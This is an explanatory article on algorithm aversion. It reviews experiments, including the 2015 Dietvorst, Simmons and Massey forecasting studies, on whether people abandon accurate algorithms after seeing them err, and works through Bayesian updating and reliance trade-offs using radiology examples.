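# Algorithm aversion after seeing an algorithm make mistakes

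## What does it mean to turn away from an algorithm after it errs, and how is it measured?

Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgment over a more accurate algorithm. The term became common for describing people who do this after seeing the algorithm err. In this literature, an algorithm is any rule, statistical model or AI system that uses information about a case to produce a forecast, diagnosis or recommendation.

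Suppose a radiologist uses a program that marks suspected tumours on difficult chest scans. The program gets 80 scans in 100 right, and she gets 75 right on her own. After it misses a tumour that she can see plainly, she starts ignoring its marks. One miss barely changes the program's record, so she will probably make more mistakes without it. But the program does fail on 20 scans in 100, and a colleague who never noticed this would repeat every one of those mistakes. Teaching clinicians about an algorithm's failures may therefore help them catch bad advice, but it may also put them off good advice.

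The case for listening to the program goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining the facts about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, later described the clinical method as thinking the facts over informally, perhaps with colleagues in a case conference, and the mechanical method as using a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to reach the decision. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the judges' experience did not change the pattern.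 *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found a smaller advantage for the mechanical method.

These results are averages, and Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians often matched the formula and substantially beat it in 6% to 16% of the studies. So we can't call a clinician's refusal to use an algorithm a mistake without checking which of the two is more accurate at her particular task. The studies also compared a person with a formula, so they don't show how well a person does using the formula's advice.

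### Three things under one name

Researchers have used "algorithm aversion" loosely. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) collects definitions that include turning against a forecaster after seeing it perform, refusing a superior algorithm because it is imperfect, and discounting a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person. It helps to separate three situations. Someone may dislike algorithms before she has any experience of them. She may use one willingly and stop after she sees it err, like the radiologist. Or she may reject a particular correct recommendation for any reason, including confidence in her own answer.

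Most people in experiments on the question did not dislike algorithms before they had any experience with them. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then read the same advice, 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could guess again. Some participants read that an algorithm had computed the number from earlier participants' estimates, while others read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true because taking an average is a very simple algorithm.

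To compare the groups, Logg and colleagues used a standard measure from research on advice, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. If she settles on 149 instead, the weight is 0.30. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. Giving the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues found it again when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and even when they guessed whom a stranger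 would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 academic researchers were asked to predict the attraction result, on average they expected the opposite.

People who show appreciation in this sense can still give algorithms too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. By the usual accuracy standard, participants should have given the person's estimate a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of nearly 1. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, 0.34 compared with 0.24, but fell much further short of the weight it deserved.

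People's preference for algorithmic advice seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which people estimated the size of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people in photographs. The advice was labeled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11 on easy pictures and by nearly 0.04 more than that on hard ones. In the second, where each participant saw both labels, participants clearly preferred the algorithm only on hard pictures. The extra effect of difficulty was small, but almost the same size in all three experiments.

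There are exceptions. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to those of a recommender system. In their own last experiment, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had the same algorithmic advice. This looks more like professional reluctance to take advice than aversion to algorithms, and the accuracy comparison rests on only three events. In Antoniou's own experiment, participants judged whether answers to economics questions were correct, and their judgments did not differ systematically by whether they believed human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers.

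These results are compatible with the claim that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err, because no participant learned how the algorithm had performed. The best-known evidence for that claim comes from forecasting experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite those experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although participants in them who had seen no performance data either favoured the algorithm or were indifferent.

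The third experiment by Bogert and colleagues, in which half of the advice was 100% too high, came close to testing whether people turn away from an algorithm after it errs. The bad advice lowered the weight people gave to the crowd by 11 percentage points and to the algorithm by more than 14. But participants only guessed, read the advice and guessed again, so they were reacting to a number that looked wrong to them rather than learning that a trusted tool had failed.

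### Bets, ratings and switches

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates and can detect small shifts. But it can't be calculated for people whose first estimate already equals the algorithm's advice, because the formula would divide by zero. Bogert and colleagues drop such cases.

Another approach is to have people bet on an estimate. Using materials from the 2015 experiments, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would set their bonus, before anyone had made one. The task was to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, and a perfect answer paid a dollar. In one group, 88% chose a statistical model over another participant. In the other, 66% chose the model over themselves. The two groups had almost the same confidence in the model, but people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's. A bet on oneself therefore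 reflects both doubt about the algorithm and faith in one's own judgment, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the doubt needs a condition in which people choose between the algorithm and another person.

The bet resembles many real decisions, where people have to choose one answer or the other, and money gives them a reason to choose carefully. But it is a coarse measure of confidence. Someone who slightly prefers the model places the same bet as someone who would never question it, so a small loss of confidence can change one person's choice but not another's.

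Trust ratings are easier to collect, and researchers can repeat them before and after an error, but it is less clear what they predict. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used seven statements to compare trust among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The statements concern AI in general ("I find artificial intelligence sinister" is one), so the answers may have little to do with the particular tool participants used. Average trust was nearly the same in the two groups, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets changed their answers after advice only a little more than half as often as the public did.

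That last figure comes from the remaining measure, switching. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. Then an AI system or a human analyst offered an identification, and they could keep their first answer or change it. Switching is the natural measure for yes-or-no judgments, which include much of medical diagnosis. But it depends heavily on how good the first answers are. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, so the cadets had less to correct.

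### Was the advice right, and did anyone follow it?

All of these measures record how far people go along with an algorithm. To say whether they *should* have gone along with it, one also has to know whether the advice was right, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Under-reliance |
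| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, more often than chance or blanket trust would achieve. The terms for over-reliance come mostly from research on cockpits and control rooms. Acting on a wrong recommendation is a commission error. Failing to act because the system raised no alarm is an omission error, which is not in the table because there was no advice to follow. Many such errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants.

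Kahn and colleagues sorted their easier trials with AI advice into the same four outcomes, but they labelled every case of following wrong advice "automation bias" and every rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion". By these definitions, the cadets showed much less automation bias than the public (3.9% of trials against 9.0%) and about the same algorithm aversion (44.4% against 45.1%). At face value, the aversion figures are alarming, because the public was five times as likely to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice, and the cadets were more than ten times as likely.

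The label is broader than the evidence supports. Participants received feedback in five practice rounds before they saw any advice, and the experiment never told them that the algorithm had been wrong, so their failure to switch wasn't a reaction to an error that had been pointed out to them. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. They apply the label just as broadly to the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, according to the paper, their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. Extreme stress may explain why the crew rejected the correct output, without any aversion to algorithms.

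The counts also cast doubt on how much of the reported aversion is real. The percentages above seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time. That is about double the 9.0% above, which fits a design where chance made the advice wrong in roughly half of the trials. The advice would then have been right in the other half, so rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials means rejecting it about nine times in ten. It is hard to believe that people who could identify most of the practice aircraft unaided disagreed with correct advice that often. The "rejections" probably include many people who already had the right answer and kept it after reading advice that agreed with them, so much of the reported aversion may be agreement.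 Kahn and colleagues do describe a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are hard to reconcile with it.

People who overrule an algorithm more often after seeing it err may be making better decisions. For example, two radiologists might start by accepting every reading from the program that gets 80 scans in 100 right. After seeing some of its failures, each rejects 20 of its next 100 readings. The first has learned what kind of scan the program tends to misread, so she rejects 15 of its 20 wrong readings and 5 of its 80 right ones, and ends up with 90 correct diagnoses. The second has only become wary and rejects readings at random, 16 of them right and 4 wrong, so she ends up with 68. Agreement with the program falls from 100% to 80% for both radiologists, even though the first now makes more correct diagnoses than before and the second makes fewer.

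To show that an error drove people away from good advice, a researcher needs more than a falling rate of agreement. She needs to know how accurate both the algorithm and the human alternative are. If people revise a first answer, she needs to record that answer before they see the advice. She also needs a comparison group that never saw the algorithm fail, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey included in their 2015 experiments.

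## What did the 2015 forecasting experiments find?

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey begin with a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off if the detour was her own idea, but she might stop trusting her GPS if it had suggested the detour. The researchers suspected that people generally lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They predicted that people willing to use an algorithm before seeing it at work would abandon it afterwards, even after watching it beat a human forecaster.

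### Practice forecasts and a bet

Five studies tested whether people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In Study 1, 361 people at a laboratory of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School acted as MBA admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants, including test scores, work experience and the quality of the interview and essay, and forecast how successful each applicant had been compared with classmates. A forecast of 70 meant the applicant had done better than about 70% of them. Success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress over the next two years. Participants also learned that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model using the same kinds of information about hundreds of past students.

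The experimenters then divided the participants at random into four groups:

- The control group went straight to the paid part of the study and saw no forecasts first.
- The "human" group made 15 practice forecasts. After each one, they saw how the applicant had really done.
- The "model" group made no practice forecasts, but saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results.
- The "model-and-human" group made 15 practice forecasts and after each one saw their own forecast, the model's and the true result.

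Everyone then made ten forecasts, with a bonus of one dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten. This choice was the study's main outcome. Participants made their own forecasts regardless of their choice, then rated their confidence in the model and in themselves.

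The other studies varied this design:

| Study | Participants | Task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA success | The model or oneself, for ten forecasts |
| 2 | 206 | MBA success | The same, but everyone saw both forecasters first |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | The model or oneself, for one forecast |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | The same as in 3a |
| 4 | 354 | MBA success | The model or another participant, for ten forecasts |

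In the airline task, online workers guessed where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing passengers in 2011. They had facts such as the state's population rank and number of major airports. There were ten practice forecasts instead of 15, and the paid forecast earned a dollar if exactly right and 15 cents less for each place it was off. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more people.

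In Study 4, the experimenters matched each participant with someone from Study 1, showed the participant exactly what that person had seen, and asked them to bet on either that person or the model. A bet on the human therefore couldn't reflect participants' faith in their own judgment.

### The size of the model's advantage

The model was more accurate than the participants in every study. In the MBA task, the correlation with the true results was .53 for the model's forecasts and .16 for the participants' (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). In the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the participants. The participants' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA studies and 90–97% larger in the airline studies.

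But the MBA model was not very good in absolute terms. In the practice rounds of Study 1, it was off by 23 percentiles on average, and participants were off by 27. If the applicants' true percentiles were spread evenly, someone who guessed 50 every time would have been off by about 25. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants' forecasts $1.38. At those rates, the model would land within 5 percentiles of the truth two or three times in 15 practice rounds and the participant about twice, a difference that someone counting the hits would hardly have noticed.

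The airline model's advantage was much easier to see. On average, its estimates were off by a little over 4 places and participants' estimates by more than 8. Always guessing the middle rank would have given an average error of about 12 places.

Each participant saw a different random selection of cases, so some saw the model do worse than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues compared the two by their average error in the practice rounds. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 610 (83%) saw the model do better. The share was about two-thirds in Studies 1 and 4 and at least 90% in the airline studies.

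### Who chose the model

The paper shows the participants' choices in a bar chart, but the data are public. Jason Collins, in *An example data analysis*, recounted the choices in Study 1, and *Reproducing the original findings* has the same counts for Study 3b. Both reanalyses matched the published results. These are the shares who bet on the model:

| | Control | Human | Model | Model-and-human |
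|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 65% | 63% | 26% | 23% |
| Study 3b | 54% | 60% | 44% | 42% |

In both studies, most people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose to rely on the model, while most who had seen them chose their own forecasts. In Study 1, practising alone and seeing their own errors did not make people more likely to choose the model, even though those errors were larger than the model's. These people had also learned from the true results how hard MBA success is to predict, so that discovery alone doesn't explain why the two groups that saw the model's forecasts chose it less often.

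The model-and-human group matters most here, because its members had the evidence they needed to compare the two forecasters. Yet across the studies they were among the least likely to choose the model. The obvious objection is that some of them had seen the model lose, and had good reason to bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore repeated their tests without those people. The paper doesn't print the shares for Studies 3a and 4 as numbers, but readers can work out the approximate gaps from the test statistics. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who saw both forecasters and people who never saw the model's forecasts:

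| | Everyone who saw both | Only those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (MBA, oneself) | 41 | 33 |
| Study 3a (airline, oneself) | 12–13 | 9–10 |
| Study 3b (airline, oneself) | 16 | 12 |
| Study 4 (MBA, another participant) | 22–24 | 16–17 |

Excluding the people who saw the model outperformed shrinks the gap but doesn't eliminate it. In Study 3a the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant (p = .111), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Study 3b had two and a half times as many people and found a similar gap, which was significant (p = .002). The lack of significance in Study 3a therefore seems more likely to be due to its small sample than to the absence of an effect.

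These narrower comparisons lose some of the benefit of random assignment because poor forecasters are more likely than good ones to see the model outperform them. The people who remain may therefore differ from those in the comparison groups. This matters little in the airline studies, where nearly everyone saw the model do better, but it could matter in Studies 1 and 4, where about a third did not.

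The same test statistics imply that 19 of the 61 people in Study 1 who saw the model beat them bet on it, compared with 2 of the 29 who saw it do no better than they did. So participants gave the model some credit for winning, but not enough to make up for the confidence they had lost in it by watching it forecast.

The effect was also much larger in Study 1 than in the airline studies, possibly because the airline model was better and its advantage more visible. If so, people respond to an algorithm's record more sensibly than the main result suggests. But the studies also differed in their participants, pay and number of forecasts at stake, so the comparison can't show whether the model's advantage explains the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues presume that people would keep using a model after seeing it err if its advantage were large enough, but in their studies people made at most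 97% more error than the model.

People's faith in themselves is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since participants in Study 4 also turned from the model to a less accurate stranger. But the gap was only a little over half the size of the one in Study 1, even though the matched participants had seen the same forecasts, and participants in Study 4 were more willing to choose the model overall. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whose own forecasts the algorithm might replace, though they warn against comparing separate experiments too closely. A radiologist deciding whether to follow a program is more like the participants in Study 1 than those in Study 4.

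### Confidence in the model and in oneself

In all four studies that made the comparison, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were significantly less confident in it than those who hadn't. Participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In Study 1, the groups that hadn't seen the model's forecasts gave it average ratings of 3.04 and 3.17, and the groups that had seen them gave it 2.49 and 2.63. In Study 3b, the average ratings were 3.75 and 3.61 from the groups that hadn't seen the forecasts and 3.34 and 3.36 from the groups that had.

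Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly only in Study 4, where the human was another participant. People who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in that participant at 3.11, compared with 2.79 among people who had seen only that participant's forecasts. The equivalent ratings for the model were 3.30 and 2.86. People therefore lost somewhat less confidence in the other participant than in the model, even though the participant's errors were larger. In the other studies, participants rated their own forecasting, so part of the contrast there is probably between how people judge themselves and how they judge anyone else, rather than between how they judge people and algorithms.

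Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether losing confidence in the model led people to bet against it. They used mediation analysis, a way to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They examined how seeing the model forecast affected people's bets, with confidence in the model and confidence in the human as the possible intermediate steps. Confidence in the model accounted for part of the effect in all four studies, but confidence in the human did not account for a significant part in any of them.

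This fits the idea that people abandon the model because they think less of it, rather than because they think more of themselves. But the confidence ratings are weaker evidence than the choices, because the experimenters randomly assigned what people saw, not how confident they felt, and asked about confidence only after people had bet on the model or themselves. Someone who has just bet on herself has a reason to rate the model poorly, so some of the ratings may be justifications for the choice rather than causes of it.

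In Study 2, the experimenters changed people's confidence in themselves by using three payment rules. All 206 participants saw both forecasters. One group earned a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, another earned a dollar for each within 20, and the third earned more the smaller their average error was. People with the easy 20-percentile target were the least likely to choose the model. Their confidence in the model was about the same as other people's (2.84 against 2.73), but they had more confidence in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). So people can reject a model without losing confidence in it, if they come to think they can manage the task themselves.

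Dietvorst and colleagues report that people were reluctant to use the model under all three rules. But every group in Study 2 saw the model's forecasts, so the study can't show that seeing them caused the reluctance.

Dietvorst and colleagues combined all five studies and sorted participants by how much more confidence they had in one forecaster than in the other. Most of those who rated both equally bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. In general, people chose the model only if they had more confidence in it than in the human. Participants rated their confidence on a coarse five-point scale, so some of these apparent ties may hide a small preference. Still, the results suggest that fewer than half of people would use an algorithm they thought was only as good as they are.

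This may help explain a puzzling result in Study 3b. Dietvorst and colleagues write that people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human. That is true of the MBA studies, but in Study 3b these people rated their confidence in the model about half a point higher, on average, than their confidence in themselves. Even so, 57% of them bet on themselves. Perhaps many of them rated the two forecasters equally and then chose themselves.

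Lower confidence in the model did not explain the whole effect. Among people who had less confidence in the model than in the human, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that confidence ratings may mean less when people have no experience of the model, or that the rating question may not have captured how strongly people disliked a model they had seen make mistakes.

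### What the experiments leave open

Study 3b probably gives the most dependable estimate of the effect's size for its task, because it had the most participants and the experimenters had fixed the target sample size in advance. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered the share of participants who chose the model from 57% to 43%. The share fell further in Study 1, from 64% to 24%, but that study had about a third as many participants. Dietvorst and colleagues disclose that they ran Study 3b because similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results. The paper's main text therefore leaves out some of their tests of the idea, and the studies it presents may make the effect look somewhat larger or more reliable than it is.

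People also rejected the model for reasons other than seeing it err. In the control groups, 35% of participants in Study 1 and 46% in Study 3b bet on themselves without having seen any forecasts. More than 40% of those who saw the model err in Study 3b still chose it. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), objected to the word "aversion" because it implies an emotional dislike, whereas someone may consistently prefer one option without disliking the other. The bets show a costly preference for the human but don't measure participants' feelings about the model.

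The choice was also all or nothing. Participants in Study 1 had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none, so they couldn't average its forecasts with their own or overrule it on one applicant. Some people counted as rejecting the model may therefore have been willing to give its forecasts considerable weight. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, later reported that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

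The experiments tested the effect of seeing a model perform. No group saw only perfect forecasts, or only the model's best ones, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of watching the model at all. Errors are the most likely cause, since the model's forecasts were usually somewhat wrong and confidence in it fell. Participants had also expected the model to be much more accurate than it was, so the same forecasts might have reduced their confidence less if they had known what to expect.

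We can't infer from these studies how clinicians would respond when a trainer shows them an algorithm's failures. Participants saw a random selection of the model's forecasts, most of them off by some number of percentiles or places, so the practice rounds gave a roughly fair picture of its accuracy. Nobody explained why the model had missed or which kinds of applicant it tended to misjudge. A trainer may show ten missed tumours in a row from a program that misses few, but she can also explain what the ten scans have in common.

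The bet couldn't have measured the benefit of such training anyway, because a radiologist who had learned which scans a program misreads would still have had to choose, before seeing the next case, whether to use the program every time or never.

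## How much should one change one's mind after seeing an error?

Some loss of confidence after an error is correct. Suppose a radiologist reads that a program gets 90% of a certain kind of scan right. The figure comes from a small trial, so she gives it only as much weight as if she had checked ten scans herself and found that the program got nine right. She gets 80% right on her own. If the program misreads the next scan, her estimate of its accuracy should fall to nine out of eleven, or 82%. If it misreads the following scan too, her estimate should fall to 75%, and she would have good reason to prefer her own reading. If the 90% had come from a trial of 1,000 scans, the same two errors would barely change her estimate.

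This is a simple use of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. How far her estimate should fall is a separate question from whether she should stop using the program. She should use it as long as its expected error on the cases she has to decide is lower than her own, by whatever measure of error matters there. A loss of confidence is excessive if it goes further than the evidence warrants, and it does harm when it makes her give up a program that would still have made fewer mistakes than she does.

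Whether to rely on an algorithm or on one's own judgment depends on which is more accurate, so some errors should count for more than others. A radiologist learns nothing about whether she or a program is better when both misread a scan, but she does learn something when the program misreads one she finds easy. People seem to react roughly this way. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people rated a system as less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. But what is easy for a person may be hard for an algorithm, so an error that looks stupid may reveal little about the algorithm's accuracy on other cases.

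### What the participants in Study 3b believed

In Study 3b, the largest of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants what they expected of each forecaster. How many of the 50 states would the model rank exactly right, and how many places off would it be on average? They asked the same about the participants' own forecasts. These are the average answers:

| | Control | Human | Model | Model-and-human | Actual |
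|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's exact forecasts, out of 50 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Own exact forecasts, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Model's average error, in places | 5.09 | 4.87 | 5.75 | 6.53 | about 4.4 |
| Own average error, in places | 8.11 | 8.73 | 7.29 | 8.28 | about 8.3 |

People with no experience expected the model to be exactly right for 30.4 states. Those who had watched only the model expected 15.2. The correct number was 6.0, so their estimate was more accurate, though still too optimistic.

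People with no experience of the forecasters estimated the model's average error at 5.09 places, which was nearly right, while people who had seen both forecasters estimated it at 6.53. The model was off by only 4.39 places on average in the practice rounds, so seeing those rounds should have lowered people's estimates, however much weight they gave them. I wouldn't rely too heavily on this result, though.

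Answers varied widely, and people who had watched only the model did not differ reliably from those with no experience. In the smaller Study 3a, which used the same task, the average estimate was instead closer to the truth among people who had seen both (6.13) than among those with no experience (7.51).

The choice of bet should depend on the gap between the two forecasters. In Study 3b, people with no experience expected the model to beat them by 3.0 places, and people who had seen both forecast expected 1.75, when the real gap was about 3.9. Those who had seen both therefore underestimated the model's advantage more. Still, the average participant in every group expected the model to have the smaller error and more exact forecasts. Given those expectations, most people should have bet on the model, but most of those who had seen it forecast bet on themselves. Betting on the model would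 have earned participants 49 cents on average instead of 30.

Averages can hide people who sincerely thought they were better than the model. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore looked at the 795 participants who expected the model to make more exact forecasts than they would. Of those who had not seen it forecast, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. So some people rejected the model after seeing it forecast, even though they still rated it above themselves on this measure. The measure is imperfect because near misses also earned money and participants stated their beliefs only after betting.

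In Study 1, the MBA task, the people who watched only the model had more reason to bet against it. Participants estimated how often each forecaster would land within 5 percentiles of the truth. Those with no experience of either forecaster said 47% for the model and 37% for themselves, when the real figures were about 18% and 14%. Those who had watched only the model said 28% for the model and 33% for themselves. They had corrected much of their optimism about the model but had seen nothing to correct their optimism about themselves, so betting on themselves fitted their beliefs. A trainer who shows clinicians an algorithm's failures and none of their own may create the same imbalance. This imbalance can't fully explain algorithm aversion, because people who had seen both forecasters still rated the model higher (37% against 32%) and mostly bet against it.

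More recent experiments have compared people's revisions directly with Bayes' rule and don't show a general overreaction. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that, across 3,430 revisions of belief about an AI's accuracy, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. That figure pools responses to the AI's successes and failures, so people might still react more strongly to failures.

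Reacting more strongly to an AI's errors than to its correct answers is not necessarily a bias. *Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated how strongly each outcome shifted people's baseline trust in an AI that stated its confidence. When the AI was overconfident, errors shifted trust more than correct answers did (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). When it was underconfident, correct answers shifted trust more than errors did (0.51 and 0.14). In both cases, people learned more from the outcome that revealed more about the AI.

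There is weaker evidence that people listen less to an AI after it makes a mistake that seems obvious to them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked at rounds where the AI contradicted something a participant was nearly sure of and the participant barely changed their belief. Participants revised their beliefs on the next task in 10.7% of cases after these rounds, compared with 22.0% after other rounds. But most of these rounds came from people who rarely revise their beliefs, and the difference became less clear once the analysis controlled for factors like this.

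### Errors that a trainer has picked

The radiologist's tally works only if the scans she sees are a fair sample. Statisticians would write her starting belief as Beta(9,1), a distribution with a mean of 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.90. Each correct reading adds one to the first number, and each error adds one to the second. Suppose a trainer shows her ten scans, five of which the program misread. If she takes them for a random sample, her belief becomes Beta(14,6), with a mean of 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70. That is below her own accuracy of 80%, so she would stop using the program. If the program really gets 90% right, she would make ten more mistakes per 100 scans without it.

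If she knows that the trainer picked the scans to include five failures, her estimate of the overall rate should stay at 0.90. With enough scans to search, a trainer could find five failures of almost any program. The failures would be evidence about the overall rate only if she also knew how many scans the trainer had searched, or if she had believed that the program never failed.

They can still change what she believes about particular kinds of scan. Suppose she learns that the program is right on only half of the scans that show old scarring, which make up a tenth of the total. If its overall accuracy is 90%, it must be right on about 94% of the other scans. She should therefore trust it less on scarred lungs and slightly more on the other nine-tenths of scans.

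### What it costs to follow less advice

Take 100 decisions with two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour. The algorithm gets 90 right and the person gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. The algorithm is right and the person wrong in 18 cases (90% of 20), and the reverse happens in 8 (80% of 10). They therefore disagree in 26 cases. If the person follows a share *r* of the right advice in these disagreements and a share *w* of the wrong advice, then:

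correct decisions = 80 + 18*r* − 8*w*

The table shows the result for several people. The last column keeps both accuracies unchanged but assumes that the person and the algorithm are both wrong in 6 cases, rather than the 2 that independence implies.

| Response to disagreement | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct, independent errors | Correct, 6 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
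| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Warier of all advice | 40% | 40% | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| More selective | 65% | 30% | 89.3 | 87.9 |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 98.0 | 94.0 |

Training that makes people warier of all advice leads to three fewer correct decisions per 100, while training that makes them selective in this way leads to 2.3 more. If people's errors are independent of the algorithm's, training improves accuracy only when it reduces how often they follow wrong advice by more than 2.25 times as much as it reduces how often they follow right advice. This is because for every 18 decisions in which rejecting the advice would turn a right answer into a wrong one, there are only 8 in which it would do the reverse. If people follow right advice 10 percentage points less often, they must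 follow wrong advice 22.5 points less often to keep the same accuracy.

Even the selective person does slightly worse than someone who always switches. To beat that person's 90 while following 30% of the wrong advice, she would have to follow more than 69% of the right advice. A hospital could therefore find that training improved its clinicians' decisions but that the algorithm alone would still have done better.

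The rate of switching doesn't show whether training has helped, as with the two radiologists who each rejected 20 readings. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person ends up with the AI's answer. It separately measures the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. With independent errors, the perfect judge follows 18 of the 26 pieces of conflicting advice, or 69%. After training, the selective person follows only 54%, which looks like too little reliance, but she does better than she did before training, when she followed 70%.

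The perfect judge is a fair standard only if the scans contain enough information to show who is right. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information. If the scans didn't help distinguish right advice from wrong, that decision-maker would follow all the advice and get 90 right.

The break-even figure also assumes that there are only two possible answers, so that either the person or the algorithm must be right when they disagree. It further assumes that training doesn't change how accurate the person is unaided, that she keeps her answer when the algorithm agrees with it, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. If following wrong advice did three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the required ratio would fall from 2.25 to 0.75.

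Shared errors raise the ratio. With 6 shared errors, the algorithm is right in 14 disagreements and the person in 4, so the ratio rises to 3.5. The gain from the same selective training shrinks from 2.3 correct decisions to 0.9, but general wariness still leads to three fewer correct decisions. If the person also missed every case that the algorithm missed, she could never gain by overruling it.

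Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the independent example, both are wrong in about 3% of the cases where they agree. With 6 shared errors, this rises to about 7%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. On average, access to the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the human or the AI alone than to a human with AI assistance.

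### When nobody checks the outcome

A person can apply these standards only if she finds out which judgment was right, and clinicians often don't. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn whether the patient had a tumour.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) present a mathematical model of a doctor who decides on one biopsy after another with the help of a machine. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she doesn't know which. She revises her belief about it by Bayes' rule, but only when she performs the biopsy, a limitation de Véricourt and Gurkan call "verification bias".

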